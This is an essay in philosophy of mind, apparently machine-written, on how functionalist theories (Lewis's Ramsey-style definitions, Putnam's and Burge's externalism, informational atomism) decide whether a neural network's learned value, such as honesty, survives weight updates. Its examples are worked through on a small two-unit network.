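# When does a learned value stay the same? Functional roles and holism in neural networks

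## Why every weight update seems to change a network's values

Functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that what a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is, regardless of what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state tends to follow injury and to produce distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing. One physical state may fill that role in humans and another in a very different creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) states more precisely that a mental state's causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behavior determine its identity. The modern version developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, when Hilary Putnam compared minds to computing machines and David Lewis showed how to define states by their causal roles. Because functionalism doesn't require any particular material, it is the obvious theory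 to use in asking whether an artificial neural network has values and whether it still has the same ones after more training. The second question is harder for a functionalist, and the difficulty begins with how networks learn.

An artificial neural network takes an input in the form of numbers and passes it through many simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*, which it passes on to further units. A common choice for the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. The units between input and output are called *hidden units*. Activations change with each input, but weights change only during training, through *weight updates*. For each update, a training program measures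 how far the outputs are from a target, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly at once. It then repeats this, often many thousands of times.

A *value* of such a network is a lasting internal state or disposition that makes the system favor some outcomes over others across many situations. A standing tendency of the weights to produce an activation that influences the output may be a value, but a single burst of that activation is not. Researchers already use the word in roughly this way. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) looked inside several language models for the ten basic human values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list, which include benevolence, power and tradition. They had the models answer real user queries, sorted the answers by whether each expressed a given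 value, and took the difference between the average activations of the two groups. This difference is a direction in the space of activations, which they call a value vector. When they pushed a model's activations along it, the model expressed the value more, for instance in its answers to Schwartz's questionnaire.

The push is the important part of that experiment, because information can be readable from a model's internal state without the model using it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which asks whether language models have pleasant and unpleasant states, treats the mere presence of some internal state as a very weak condition. To count as a value, a state must have the right *functional role*, the pattern of causes and effects that links it to inputs, other states and outputs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) observes that functionalism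 doesn't settle whether agents built on language models have desires until someone specifies the role in question.

The least selective specification is the *total role*: all of a state's actual and possible causes and effects, with nothing left out. Its attraction is that nobody then has to defend a choice of which effects count. Its cost is that these three claims cannot all be true:

1. Total roles individuate values (that is, they settle what makes a value the value it is). Same total role, same value; different total role, different value.
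2. Every weight update changes the total role of every state in the network.
3. Some values survive some weight updates.

The first claim implies that a value survives an update only if its total role stays the same. But every update changes every total role, according to the second claim, so no value survives an update. This contradicts the third claim.

One could drop the third claim and accept that training replaces every value at every step. This is consistent, but it means that if a developer trains a model to be honest and then trains it on tax law, the original honesty is gone, whatever the developer finds by testing the model. It also means that a value could not grow stronger or weaker, since that requires the same value to be present throughout. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, compares states that depend on everything else in a system to the total configuration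 of a computer, the contents of every register and every cell on the disk, which occurs rarely and lasts only a moment. Values that brief would not meet the definition above, which requires a value to last.

### A network with two hidden units

The second claim sounds like an exaggeration, and a very small network shows why it mostly isn't. Suppose the network scores options and the option with the higher score wins. Each option comes with two numbers, its honesty h and its benefit b. There are two hidden units, v and u:

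v = ReLU(1.0h + 0.2b)

u = ReLU(0.1h + 1.0b)

score = 2v + u

Option A is honest but brings no benefit (h = 1, b = 0). It gives v = 1.0 and u = 0.1, for a score of 2.1. Option B is beneficial but not honest (h = 0, b = 1). It gives v = 0.2 and u = 1.0, for a score of 1.4, so A wins. Unit v responds mainly to honesty and counts double in the score, so v and the weights around it are the place to look for an honesty value, if the network has one.

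One way to find out what v contributes is through an *intervention*, in which we set an internal state to a chosen value and see what follows. Suppose we multiply v's activation by some factor k and leave everything else alone. A then scores 2k + 0.1 and B scores 0.4k + 1.0. They tie when 1.6k = 0.9, or k = 0.5625. If v is weakened below that fraction of its normal strength, B wins. This flip point is part of v's total role because it measures how far v can be weakened before the choice changes.

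Suppose an update raises the b-to-u weight from 1.0 to 1.1. No weight into or out of v has changed, so v responds to A and B exactly as before and sends on the same numbers. But B now scores 0.4k + 1.1, and the flip point has moved to 0.625. Raising the other weight into u instead, from 0.1 to 0.2, would move the flip point to 0.5. The effect of v on the choice depends on whatever else feeds into the choice, which is nearly everything in a densely connected network.

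A more general argument uses a 2020 result by Petzka and colleagues about ReLU networks with one hidden layer, cited in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026). Apart from degenerate cases, two settings of the weights compute the same function only if reordering and rescaling the hidden units can turn one into the other. Any other update therefore changes the output for some input. For each hidden unit, either its activation on that input has changed, so its causes work differently, or its activation is the same but now accompanies a different output, so its effects work differently. In both cases, the unit's total role has changed.

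The test network is one of the degenerate cases. As long as h and b never go below zero, neither unit switches off, and the score is 2.1h + 1.4b. Many settings of the weights give that same sum. For example, raising the b-to-v weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowering the b-to-u weight from 1.0 to 0.8 leaves every score unchanged, but the flip point of v drops to 0.5. Comparing only outputs can therefore miss a change in a state's role.

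### Five changes

The five cases below are tests for any proposal about when a value stays the same. They all start from the original network. The flip point is again the fraction of v's normal strength at which A and B tie.

| | What changes | Score of A | Score of B | Flip point of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5625 |
| Change 1 | b-to-u weight goes from 1.0 to 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.625 |
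| Change 2 | b-to-u weight goes from 1.0 to 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.0625 |
| Change 3 | v's incoming weights double, its outgoing weight halves | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5625 |
| Change 4 | v's two incoming weights trade places | 0.5 | 3.0 | none: B wins at any strength |
| Change 5 | no weight changes; the h input now tracks what looks honest to a rater | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.5625 |

A good criterion should let the honesty value survive Change 1. The network now gives benefit slightly more credit, and a person who did the same would not thereby stop valuing honesty. But even this mild update reverses some choices. For example, a less honest version of A, with h = 0.7 and b = 0, scores 1.47, which beats B's original 1.4 but loses to B's new 1.5. If the criterion required identical behavior, the honesty value would fail to survive Change 1 and almost every real update.

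Change 2 moves the same weight further in the same direction, so that B now beats A by 2.2 to 2.1. The network may have lost its honesty value, or it may still have the value but with a stronger one that outweighs it. One reason to think the value survives is that v still adds 2.0 to A's score and 0.4 to B's, and it still decides some choices. Against an option with h = 0 and b = 0.9, which scores 1.98, A wins, but without v it would lose badly. One reason to think the value is lost is that a value is supposed to make the system favor some outcomes over others, and in the choice between A and B, which seemed to display the honesty value, the network now favors the dishonest option. A criterion could reasonably count the value as kept or lost, but the verdict should not depend merely on the b-to-u weight having passed 1.7, where A and B tie, unless this pair of options matters more than others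 for some reason.

In Change 3, v's activation doubles on every input and then counts half as much, so its contribution to the score stays the same. This works because ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for other common functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. Many kinds of network do allow similar transformations, however. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of them, includes one for attention, the part of a language model that lets one position in a text draw on others. Multiplying one set of attention weights by any invertible matrix and compensating in another set leaves the output unchanged. It would be odd if changes like these destroyed a value, but a careless measurement could easily make it look as though they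 had. Doubling v's activation quadruples its variance, and *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder a ranking of units by variance, while a ranking by effect on the output stays the same.

Even Change 3 may alter the total role. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, proves that the balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights affects what it later learns. In one example, eight units start with identical contributions. If their balances match, all eight end up sharing the learned feature. If one unit has a large outgoing weight relative to its incoming weights and the other seven have the reverse, that one unit takes over the feature and the contributions of the other seven fade to nothing. The network's final predictions are the same in both cases.

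The test network shows a little of this after a single update. Suppose training raises A's score by moving each weight by 0.1 times that weight's effect on the score. A goes to 2.722 both in the original network and after Change 3, but B goes to 1.43 in the original and 1.49 after Change 3. If "possible effects" include what a state would do after further training, then Change 3 has changed v's total role without changing any present output. A strict functionalist would then have to say that the honesty value is gone. That seems to me too fine a distinction for any ordinary notion of a value, and it counts against the first claim.

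Change 4 is the one a criterion must catch. Unit v keeps its position and outgoing weight, but its two incoming weights have swapped, so it now responds to benefit instead of honesty, and B wins by 3.0 to 0.5. Someone who had labelled v "the honesty unit" and checked only that it was still present, active and influential would miss this. Checking only the final choice isn't enough either, because B also wins after Change 2, where v still responds to honesty.

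Change 5 happens outside the network. Suppose that h used to measure whether an option was honest and now measures whether it looks honest to a human rater. A convincing lie with no benefit used to enter as h = 0 and score 0, but now enters as h = 1 and scores 2.1. The weights are the same, and the network still responds the same way to any given pair of numbers. The role of v has changed only if it extends beyond the network's inputs to what they track in the world, in which case the network now favors the appearance of honesty. Philosophers have argued over whether to include the outside world in the same way for human beliefs and desires, and anyone proposing a criterion for networks has to take a position and justify it.

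### Updates that leave a role exactly as it was

Taken literally, the second claim is false. Reordering or rescaling units can leave a network's function intact, as in Change 3. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe units that never switch on because they receive a negative sum whatever the input. Small changes to the weights of such a unit don't affect the output. A small change to the weight between two units in neighboring layers also generally has no effect if the units are never active together, because on any input either the first outputs zero or the second stays off. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) adds the case of identical units, where outgoing weight can shift from one to another as long as the total stays fixed. These further exceptions are probably not rare in deep networks. Grigsby and colleagues estimated, from randomly initialized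 networks, that the chance that reordering and rescaling are the only changes that preserve the function falls as depth increases.

How far this helps the strict functionalist depends on what "possible" covers in the definition of a total role. No input will ever switch on a dead unit, but an experimenter can do so by intervening, and then the unit's outgoing weights matter. So even in this case the dead unit's own total role has changed if interventions count, though not if only inputs count.

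Some large language models have idle parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) lists one model with 128 experts per layer, of which 8 run on any given token, and another with 32, of which 4 run. The rest contribute nothing to the layer's output for that token, so an update confined to them leaves that output unchanged. But this is true only for that token, whereas a total role covers every possible input. The update would leave a value entirely untouched only if no input that involves the value used the altered experts.

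Rounding also prevents some weight updates from changing a network's values. Computers store weights with limited precision. In bf16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, neighboring numbers near a weight w are roughly |w|/128 apart. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) explains that rounding to the nearest such number discards any update smaller than half the gap. Just above 1.0, the gap is about 0.0078, so an update that would raise the b-to-u weight from 1.0 to 1.003 leaves it at 1.0, and v's flip point stays at exactly 0.5625.

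Often rounding only postpones the change. Many training programs keep a second, more precise copy of the weights, where the small steps add up. A second update of the same size brings that copy to 1.006, which rounds to about 1.0078, and the flip point moves. Without the precise copy, the small steps are lost for good, as *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports for models that control robots. Even so, an update that leaves most of the rounded weights unchanged can still change the network. Gao and Gao found that only 0.4 to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed per step in a model with 1.7 billion of them, but that is about seven million weights or more, and Change 1 needed only one.

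## Defining mental states by their causal roles, 1970–1972

A functionalist can define a value by part of its causal role rather than all of it. The philosopher David Lewis defined mental states by only the part of their roles that some theory describes, so the rest can vary. He developed the method for scientific terms generally in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He then applied it to the mind in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), where he introduced it with a murder story.

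### X, Y and Z

A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room of a country house, announces that three people, X, Y and Z, conspired to kill Mr. Body, and describes at length what each of them did. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. Y set a time bomb in the attic. X then met Z in the billiard room and handed over a lead pipe. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they can work out what the names mean, because "X" means whoever did what the story says X did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other trio, the listeners must conclude that X is Plum.

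Lewis calls the names that the story introduces *T-terms*, for "theoretical", and all the words that the listeners already understood *O-terms*, for "old" or "original". O-terms needn't describe anything observable. The method then has five steps:

1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, the *postulate* T[t], where t is the list of new terms.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, which gives T[x]. Any list of things that makes T[x] true is a *realization* of the theory.
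3. Put "there are" in front: ∃x T[x]. This is the *Ramsey sentence*, which says that the theory has at least one realization.
4. Strengthen it to say that exactly one list of things realizes the theory: ∃₁x T[x].
5. Define the new terms as names for the members of that list: t = the x such that T[x].

The last step defines all the new terms at once. X can't be defined alone, because X's part in the story includes giving Z the pipe. The definition still isn't circular, because it contains only variables and old words. "X" names nothing if no trio fits the story, like "the moon of Venus", or if two trios fit, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons.

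The third step comes from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. In *Theories* (1929), he proposed writing a theory as the claim that there are some α, β and γ that satisfy its axioms, together with a "dictionary" connecting them to the facts the theory explains. The rewritten theory keeps everything the original implies in the old vocabulary. Ramsey compared the sentences of such a theory to those in a story that begins "Once upon a time", which have no complete meaning outside the story.

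Lewis added the explicit definitions, which Ramsey thought unnecessary and even a hindrance. Ramsey imagined a man who moves among three places and has a theory of their colors, but no law yet for the color of the third place. An explicit definition must still settle that color, for example by counting the place as red whenever the man hasn't seen it to be blue. If he later finds that its color follows a cycle, he can't just add the new law, because it conflicts with the definition. He has to change the definitions "and so the meaning of the whole".

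The last pages of *How to Define Theoretical Terms* discuss what happens to definitions when a theory changes. One option is to redefine the terms with every revision, but then their meanings keep changing. Treating each small change as no change doesn't help, because enough small changes would add up to a real one. The other option is to keep the original definition and let the terms name whatever comes closest to fitting it. Lewis thought he could defend either option, though with some drawbacks, and he left the question open.

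The same choice arises in training, although there the description can stay fixed while the network changes. A researcher can compare each version of the network with the previous one or with a fixed description. Suppose training raises the test network's b-to-v weight from 0.2 in steps of 0.1. Each version looks much like the one before. After four steps, however, B beats A by 2.2 to 2.1, and after eight, v responds as strongly to benefit as to honesty. Only the comparison with a fixed description shows that the small changes have added up to a loss.

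### Terms that stand or fall together

To define mental states, Lewis uses common-sense psychology as the theory. He suggests collecting all the platitudes about how stimuli, mental states and behavior cause one another, and others such as "toothache is a kind of pain". He includes only platitudes that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. A toy version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has four platitudes about pain. Its Ramsey sentence is roughly "There are states x, y, z and w such that bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to cause y, z, w and wincing or moaning." Here x is pain, y is the belief that something is wrong with the body, z is the desire to be out of that state, and w is anxiety.

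A fuller theory would also contain platitudes about y, z and w, and these would mention further states. Since one postulate defines all the terms, a clause about any one of them helps define all the others. Lewis accepts that mental terms therefore "stand or fall together". If nothing in a creature comes close to fitting common-sense psychology, the creature has no pain, beliefs or desires.

Lewis illustrated this with an extreme case. He supposed that the theory includes the claim that people never believe they are in pain unless they are, and that this claim matters so much that states which violate it don't come close to fitting the theory. If the state that usually plays the role of that belief then occurred in someone without the state that usually plays the role of pain, that person would no longer be in any mental state. Lewis neither endorsed nor rejected the two suppositions; he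 used them to show that his definitions leave room for infallible introspection. Without them, a single lapse wouldn't have this effect, but if a person's states fit the theory badly enough, none of them would count as mental states.

Lewis's definitions are therefore holistic, though less so than definitions by total role, because they leave out causes and effects that no platitude mentions. No platitude specifies a flip point, so Change 1 can move v's flip point without making any platitude false. The risk to the definitions is that a postulate joining all the platitudes with "and" is false if any one of them is false. This risk is one source of the general holism objection to functionalism.

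### Most of the platitudes, or the nearest fit

Lewis built in two kinds of tolerance. The first replaces the single conjunction with a *cluster*, a disjunction of all conjunctions of most of the platitudes. With ten platitudes, "most" means at least six, so the cluster joins 386 conjunctions with "or", one for each way of choosing six or more platitudes. A creature can therefore violate any four platitudes and still satisfy the cluster.

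The second is *near-realization*. Suppose the detective gets everything right except that Y went to the attic at 11:37, not 11:17. Strictly, the story is true of nobody, but it would be perverse to conclude that X, Y and Z don't exist. Lewis lets the names refer to the nearest realization, if there is a single nearest one and it is near enough. He concedes that the notion is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". *How to Define Theoretical Terms* suggests finding a slightly weaker theory T′ whose realizations are exactly the near-realizations of T. T′ then defines the terms, and the rest of T becomes further claims about the things they name.

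A cluster is one way to construct such a T′. Neither paper gives a measure of nearness or a threshold for being near enough, and both omissions matter for a network that changes by small amounts.

### A postulate for the test network

Here is a small postulate for an honesty value, with x as the variable:

1. x responds more to honesty than to benefit.
2. x raises the score.
3. When an honest option with no benefit competes with a beneficial option with no honesty, the honest one wins.

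| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clauses v satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Change 1 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Change 2 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Change 3 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Change 4 | no | yes | no | 1 |

If satisfying most of the clauses is enough, the honesty value survives Changes 1, 2 and 3 but not Change 4. These results are plausible. The postulate doesn't determine whether the value survives Change 5 until someone decides whether "honesty" means the number h or honesty in the world.

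The cluster is too easy to satisfy. In the original network, unit u also satisfies two of the three clauses, because it raises the score (clause 2) and the honest option wins (clause 3), although not because of u. Two states now realize the cluster, and when two states occupy a role, its name refers to nothing. The nearest-realization rule would pick v, which satisfies all three clauses. A better repair is to change clause 3 to "the honest option wins and would lose if we switched x off." A loses to B by 0.1 to 1.0 without v, but still wins by 2.0 to 0.4 without u. Unit u now satisfies only clause 2, and the table for v stays the same.

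Real models contain many more candidates, because a state can be a direction in activation space as well as a single unit. The value vectors that Han and colleagues extracted are directions of this kind, and many slightly different directions would probably satisfy clauses as rough as these. The 1972 definition would then imply that the model has no honesty value. Lewis later relaxed the requirement of a single realizer, as Raatikainen recounts in *Troubles with the Canberra Plan*, and suggested that a term with several realizers is ambiguous or has indeterminate reference. That rule seems better for networks, because two nearly parallel directions are hardly evidence that the value is missing.

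Counting arbitrary collections as states creates a worse problem. Raatikainen raises an objection that goes back to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Max Newman. If a theory implies nothing false in the old vocabulary, its Ramsey sentence is almost trivially true as long as the world contains enough objects, because some arbitrary sets of them will have the required pattern. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, gives a similar example of a functional description that is too easily satisfied. A machine alternates between two states and announces "Odd" or "Even" as it counts ones. If someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice, we could pair the water's configuration each time with one of the machine's states, and the heat it exchanges with one of the announcements, and claim that the bucket counts.

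Block rules out the bucket by requiring that a realization would also have behaved correctly if the input had been different. Interventions allow a similar check on networks. The repaired clause 3 excludes u because it depends on what would happen with u switched off, whereas the original clause depended only on who won.

### Valuing, and valuing honesty

In a footnote, Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, just as centigrade temperature relates objects to numbers. A theory of the mind then doesn't need a separate T-term for each of the endless things a person can believe. Block gives another reason to treat belief this way. A list of separate states would leave out the obvious connection between the belief that John loves Mary and the belief that Mary loves John.

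If valuing works the same way, there is one relation of valuing with many possible objects, and a functionalist has to explain both what makes a state a valuing and what makes it a valuing of honesty. In the small postulate, clause 2 bears on what makes the state a valuing, clause 1 bears on what its object is, and clause 3 bears on both. On this crude account, v is still a valuing after Change 4, but its object is now benefit.

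If we instead leave v's incoming weights alone and set its outgoing weight to zero, v still detects honesty but no longer raises any option's score, and B wins by 1.0 to 0.1. Unit v then satisfies one clause out of three, just as it did after Change 4. The count is the same even though Change 4 altered what the network valued, while this change stops v from being a state of valuing at all. A real account of valuing would need more than "raises the score", but that is a matter for theories of desire.

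### The role or the state that fills it

Even with the clauses fixed, "the honesty value" could refer to two things. *Role functionalists* identify a mental state with the property of having some state that fills the role, while *realizer functionalists* identify it with the particular state that fills it. Block explains that Lewis used both notions under different names. "Pain" refers to whatever fills the role, which might be a brain state in a human and a circuit state in a robot, much as "the winning number" might be 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. "Having pain" refers to what the human and the robot share.

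The two readings differ after an update that swaps all the incoming and outgoing weights of v and u. The network makes the same choices as before, but u now does what v did. On the role reading, the network still has the same honesty value, while on the realizer reading, a different state is now the honesty value.

The two readings also differ on Changes 1 and 3. If the realizer is v's exact set of weights, it survives Change 1, which affects some choices, but not Change 3, which affects none. A realizer functionalist could avoid this by describing the realizer more coarsely, such as "whatever is in v's position", but exchanging the units would still destroy the value. The role reading is more sensible for deciding whether a value survives, since rearranging parts of the same kind shouldn't matter.

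The realizer reading has an advantage in explaining causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that if a neural state completely explains why someone winces, the further property of having some state in the pain role plays no part in causing the wince. In the test network, it is v's activation that raises A's score and that an experimenter can change. A functionalist can accept this and still use the role to decide whether the value has survived the update and which state to intervene on, even if that state is now a different unit.

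Lewis later allowed that an individual can be in a given mental state even if the state doesn't fill its usual role in them. According to *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), he wanted to make room for a "madman" who feels pain for unusual reasons and reacts to it in unusual ways. On his revised view, someone is in pain if they are in the state that fills the pain role in the appropriate population. The appropriate population depends on considerations such as whether the individual belongs to it, whether they are exceptional in it, and whether it is a natural kind such as a species.

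This would be a poor rule for updated networks. Suppose there are a hundred copies of the test network and one undergoes Change 4. Unit v still fills the honesty role in the other ninety-nine, so the changed copy might count as valuing honesty even though it prefers the dishonest option. *Of Mice and Madmen* raises the broader objection that if we define states mainly by what is normal for a population, we can interpret any individual as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. To find out what an updated network values, we have to look at the role its own states play.

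### Choosing and weighting the clauses

The verdict on Change 2 depends on how much each clause counts, which Lewis's method does not specify. If the clauses count equally, v satisfies two of the three, so the value survives. If clause 3 counts double, v scores two out of four, which is not most, so the value disappears exactly when the b-to-u weight passes 1.7. The case for using that threshold is only as strong as the case for counting clause 3 double.

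Dividing the clauses differently has a similar effect. We could replace clause 3 with ten clauses, which say that A beats an option with h = 0 and b = 0.1, an option with h = 0 and b = 0.2, and so on up to b = 1.0. After Change 2, A beats all of these options except the last, so unit v now satisfies eleven of the twelve clauses, even though the network is the same. The phrase "most of the platitudes" therefore means little until we decide what counts as one platitude.

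A clause can also be compulsory. In Lewis's introspection example, the crucial platitudes are outside the cluster, so satisfying other platitudes can't make up for violating them. Clause 1 should probably be compulsory too, because a state that responds mainly to benefit shouldn't count as valuing honesty, however many other clauses it satisfies.

Lewis draws the clauses of his definitions from platitudes that are common knowledge. This approach, known as *analytic* or *conceptual functionalism*, tries to capture what people ordinarily mean by words such as "pain". For honesty, a platitude might be that someone who values it tends to tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Such definitions keep the inquiry on honesty as people understand it. But Raatikainen doubts that there is always a stable, shared set of platitudes. Knowledge may be spread unevenly through a community, so that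 most members, including the philosopher drawing up the list, lack some of it. A list of platitudes also leaves open how much weight each one should get.

The alternative is *psychofunctionalism*, Block's name for a functionalism that takes its clauses from empirical psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of depression, which experiments might distinguish from sadness or listlessness even where intuition can't. The theory can also leave out states for which there is no evidence, even if common sense accepts them. One objection is that it would deny our mental states to creatures whose causal patterns match ours roughly but not in detail. Another is that if the findings depart far enough from common sense, the resulting theory may no longer be about the states we started with.

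For a network, empirical clauses would probably come from interventions, which can produce arbitrarily precise measurements. Suppose researchers found that the flip point of honesty-related units in many similar networks lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and made this a compulsory clause. Change 1 would then destroy the honesty value, because it moves the flip point to 0.625. Adding more such clauses would bring the definition closer to the total role, until almost every update broke one of them. Common-sense clauses are coarse enough to avoid this, but researchers can't use them to decide how far the flip point may move before the value is gone.

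## Where a role ends: inside the system or out in the world, 1975–1990

The postulate for the test network required an honesty value to respond more to honesty than to benefit, but it didn't specify whether "honesty" meant the number h or the honesty of the options themselves. These differ in Change 5, where h starts to track what looks honest to a rater. In the 1970s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge raised the same problem about human thought by describing pairs of people who are identical on the inside but seem to be thinking about different things.

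### Twin Earth and arthritis

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth except that its lakes and seas hold a liquid with a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated to XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earth speaker, Oscar₁, and his Twin Earth counterpart, Oscar₂, could have been exact duplicates, down to their feelings and inner speech. Putnam argued that Oscar₁'s word "water" nevertheless applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ.

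Putnam had to defend the claim that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750. He argued that when people point to a glass and call its contents water, they intend the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as most of what their community calls water. Whether a sample is the same liquid is a scientific question that may take decades to answer. An Earth speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have been making a mistake that later chemists could correct. Putnam also noted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and had the same concept of both, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms.

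Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, changed the society instead of the chemistry. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, but he thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, history and dispositions up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments. There the word doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. Burge concluded that in this community the man probably has no beliefs about arthritis, although nothing inside him is different.

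Putnam summed up his argument by saying that meanings "just ain't in the head". *Foundations of Mind*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls this misleading. On Burge's view, the twins' thoughts themselves differ, and the outside world helps to determine which thoughts they are. Putnam later admitted that he had wavered between taking meanings out of the mind and no longer thinking of the mind as something in the head. *Problem Set 06*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reproduces the passage.

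Burge's case also applies to networks. Suppose two laboratories train identical copies of a network on identical numbers, but the annotators at one laboratory count tactful lies as honest. The two networks end up with the same weights, but if Burge is right about the patient, they don't value the same thing.

### Short arms and long arms

How a functionalist should interpret these cases depends on where a role ends. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, calls a role "short-arm" if it stops at the skin and "long-arm" if it reaches into the world. Likewise, a *narrow role* includes a state's causes and effects only up to the system's own inputs and outputs, while a *wide role* also includes things in the environment. The Oscars' states have the same narrow roles but different wide roles, because H₂O causes Oscar₁'s thoughts about what he calls water and XYZ causes Oscar₂'s. Patricia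 Kitcher defended a "wide functionalism" for psychology in 1985, and Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*, argued for long-arm roles without a separate narrow component.

Narrow roles are good for explaining behavior. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone on Earth and their twin both come in from a long hike, say "I want some water" and head for the kitchen. The same explanation seems to fit both. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives a case in which two beliefs about the same man and the same danger lead to different behavior. If Block believes "I am in danger of being run over", he jumps aside. If he believes only "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he may stay where he is, because he may not know that he is Ned Block. A description that mentions only the man and the danger leaves out the difference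 between the two beliefs.

The trouble with narrow roles is that they depend on how a system happens to receive its inputs. If we describe human inputs as activity in particular sensory receptors, then creatures with different nervous systems can't share our beliefs, however similarly they reason. The same thing happens in a very simple network. Take a copy of the test network that receives honesty on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, with the weights on that input divided by ten:

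v = ReLU(0.1h′ + 0.2b)

u = ReLU(0.01h′ + 1.0b)

Every option gets the same score as before. But per unit of input, v now responds twice as strongly to benefit as to honesty, so by that measure it fails the first clause of the postulate. We get the right answer only if we ask how a fully honest option affects v, which means referring to the world outside the system.

*Two-factor theories* keep both kinds of description. In Block's 1986 version, a thought's meaning has an internal factor, which is its narrow role in reasoning and decision, and an external factor, which covers what the thought refers to or what would make it true. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" differ only in their internal factor. "Water is greenish" has the same internal factor on Earth and Twin Earth, but its external factor changes.

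The internal factor also helps determine the external one. For example, everyone uses "I" by the same rule, but the rule picks out a different person for each speaker. Block describes narrow meaning as fixing a function from contexts to the things referred to. Unit v fits this description well. Its narrow role is to favor options with a high h, and the surroundings determine what a high h indicates.

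Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what holds the two factors together, since nothing seems to stop a sentence from having the inferential role of "Water is greenish" while being true only if 3 is prime. Block replied that a two-factor theory doesn't have to restrict which inferential roles go with which truth conditions. For a network, at least, the connection is clear. It consists of whatever equipment, software or people turn an option into the number h, and Change 5 replaces only that part.

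### Internal relations remain

Neither boundary makes a role less holistic. Change 1 takes place entirely inside the network and moves v's flip point, so it changes v's narrow total role. It also changes v's wide total role, which contains the same internal relations plus relations to the environment. A criterion based on wide total roles is therefore at least as strict about updates as one based on narrow total roles. Describing inputs by what they measure removes differences in encoding, as with the scale from 0 to 10, but it doesn't remove any relation between v and u.

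The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) explains how two-factor theories make meaning somewhat more stable. If only the narrow factor is holistic, two people with different beliefs can still disagree about whether pork chops are better in Memphis than in Portland, because their sentences have the same truth conditions. We can also match their inferences by subject matter and count their narrow meanings as similar if most of the inferences match. Similarly, we can match v's connections before and after Change 1, since h and b still measure the same things, and find that little has changed. But all the stability comes from the external factor, and the narrow role remains as sensitive to change as before.

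Leaving out some causes and effects also makes a role less demanding, wherever its boundary lies. Block compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects of herring that are connected with human dining. Conceptual role similarly includes only those that matter to inference and decision. Block says that the crucial question for such a theory is what counts as the same conceptual role, but he doesn't answer it. Someone who draws the same conclusion more slowly needn't mean anything different. It is harder to decide whether two people mean the same thing by "tiger" if only one infers that a tiger is dangerous, or only one infers that it is an animal.

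### Content without a role

Fodor went further and removed internal relations from content altogether. According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor built on the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that a mental symbol DOG carries information about dogs if it is a law of nature that dogs cause occurrences of DOG. Fodor added that no concept depends on any other for its content, hence the name *informational atomism*. On this view, a person can have the concept TWO without the concept PRIME, even though two is necessarily prime. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, concludes that a person could then have just one belief content and no others.

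Atomism gives sensible results for the first four changes without requiring a decision about flip points or the number of clauses. Changes 1 and 2 alter a weight into u, so v still covaries with exactly what it did before. Change 3 doubles v's activation without altering what raises or lowers it. After Change 4, v covaries mainly with benefit, so its content has changed.

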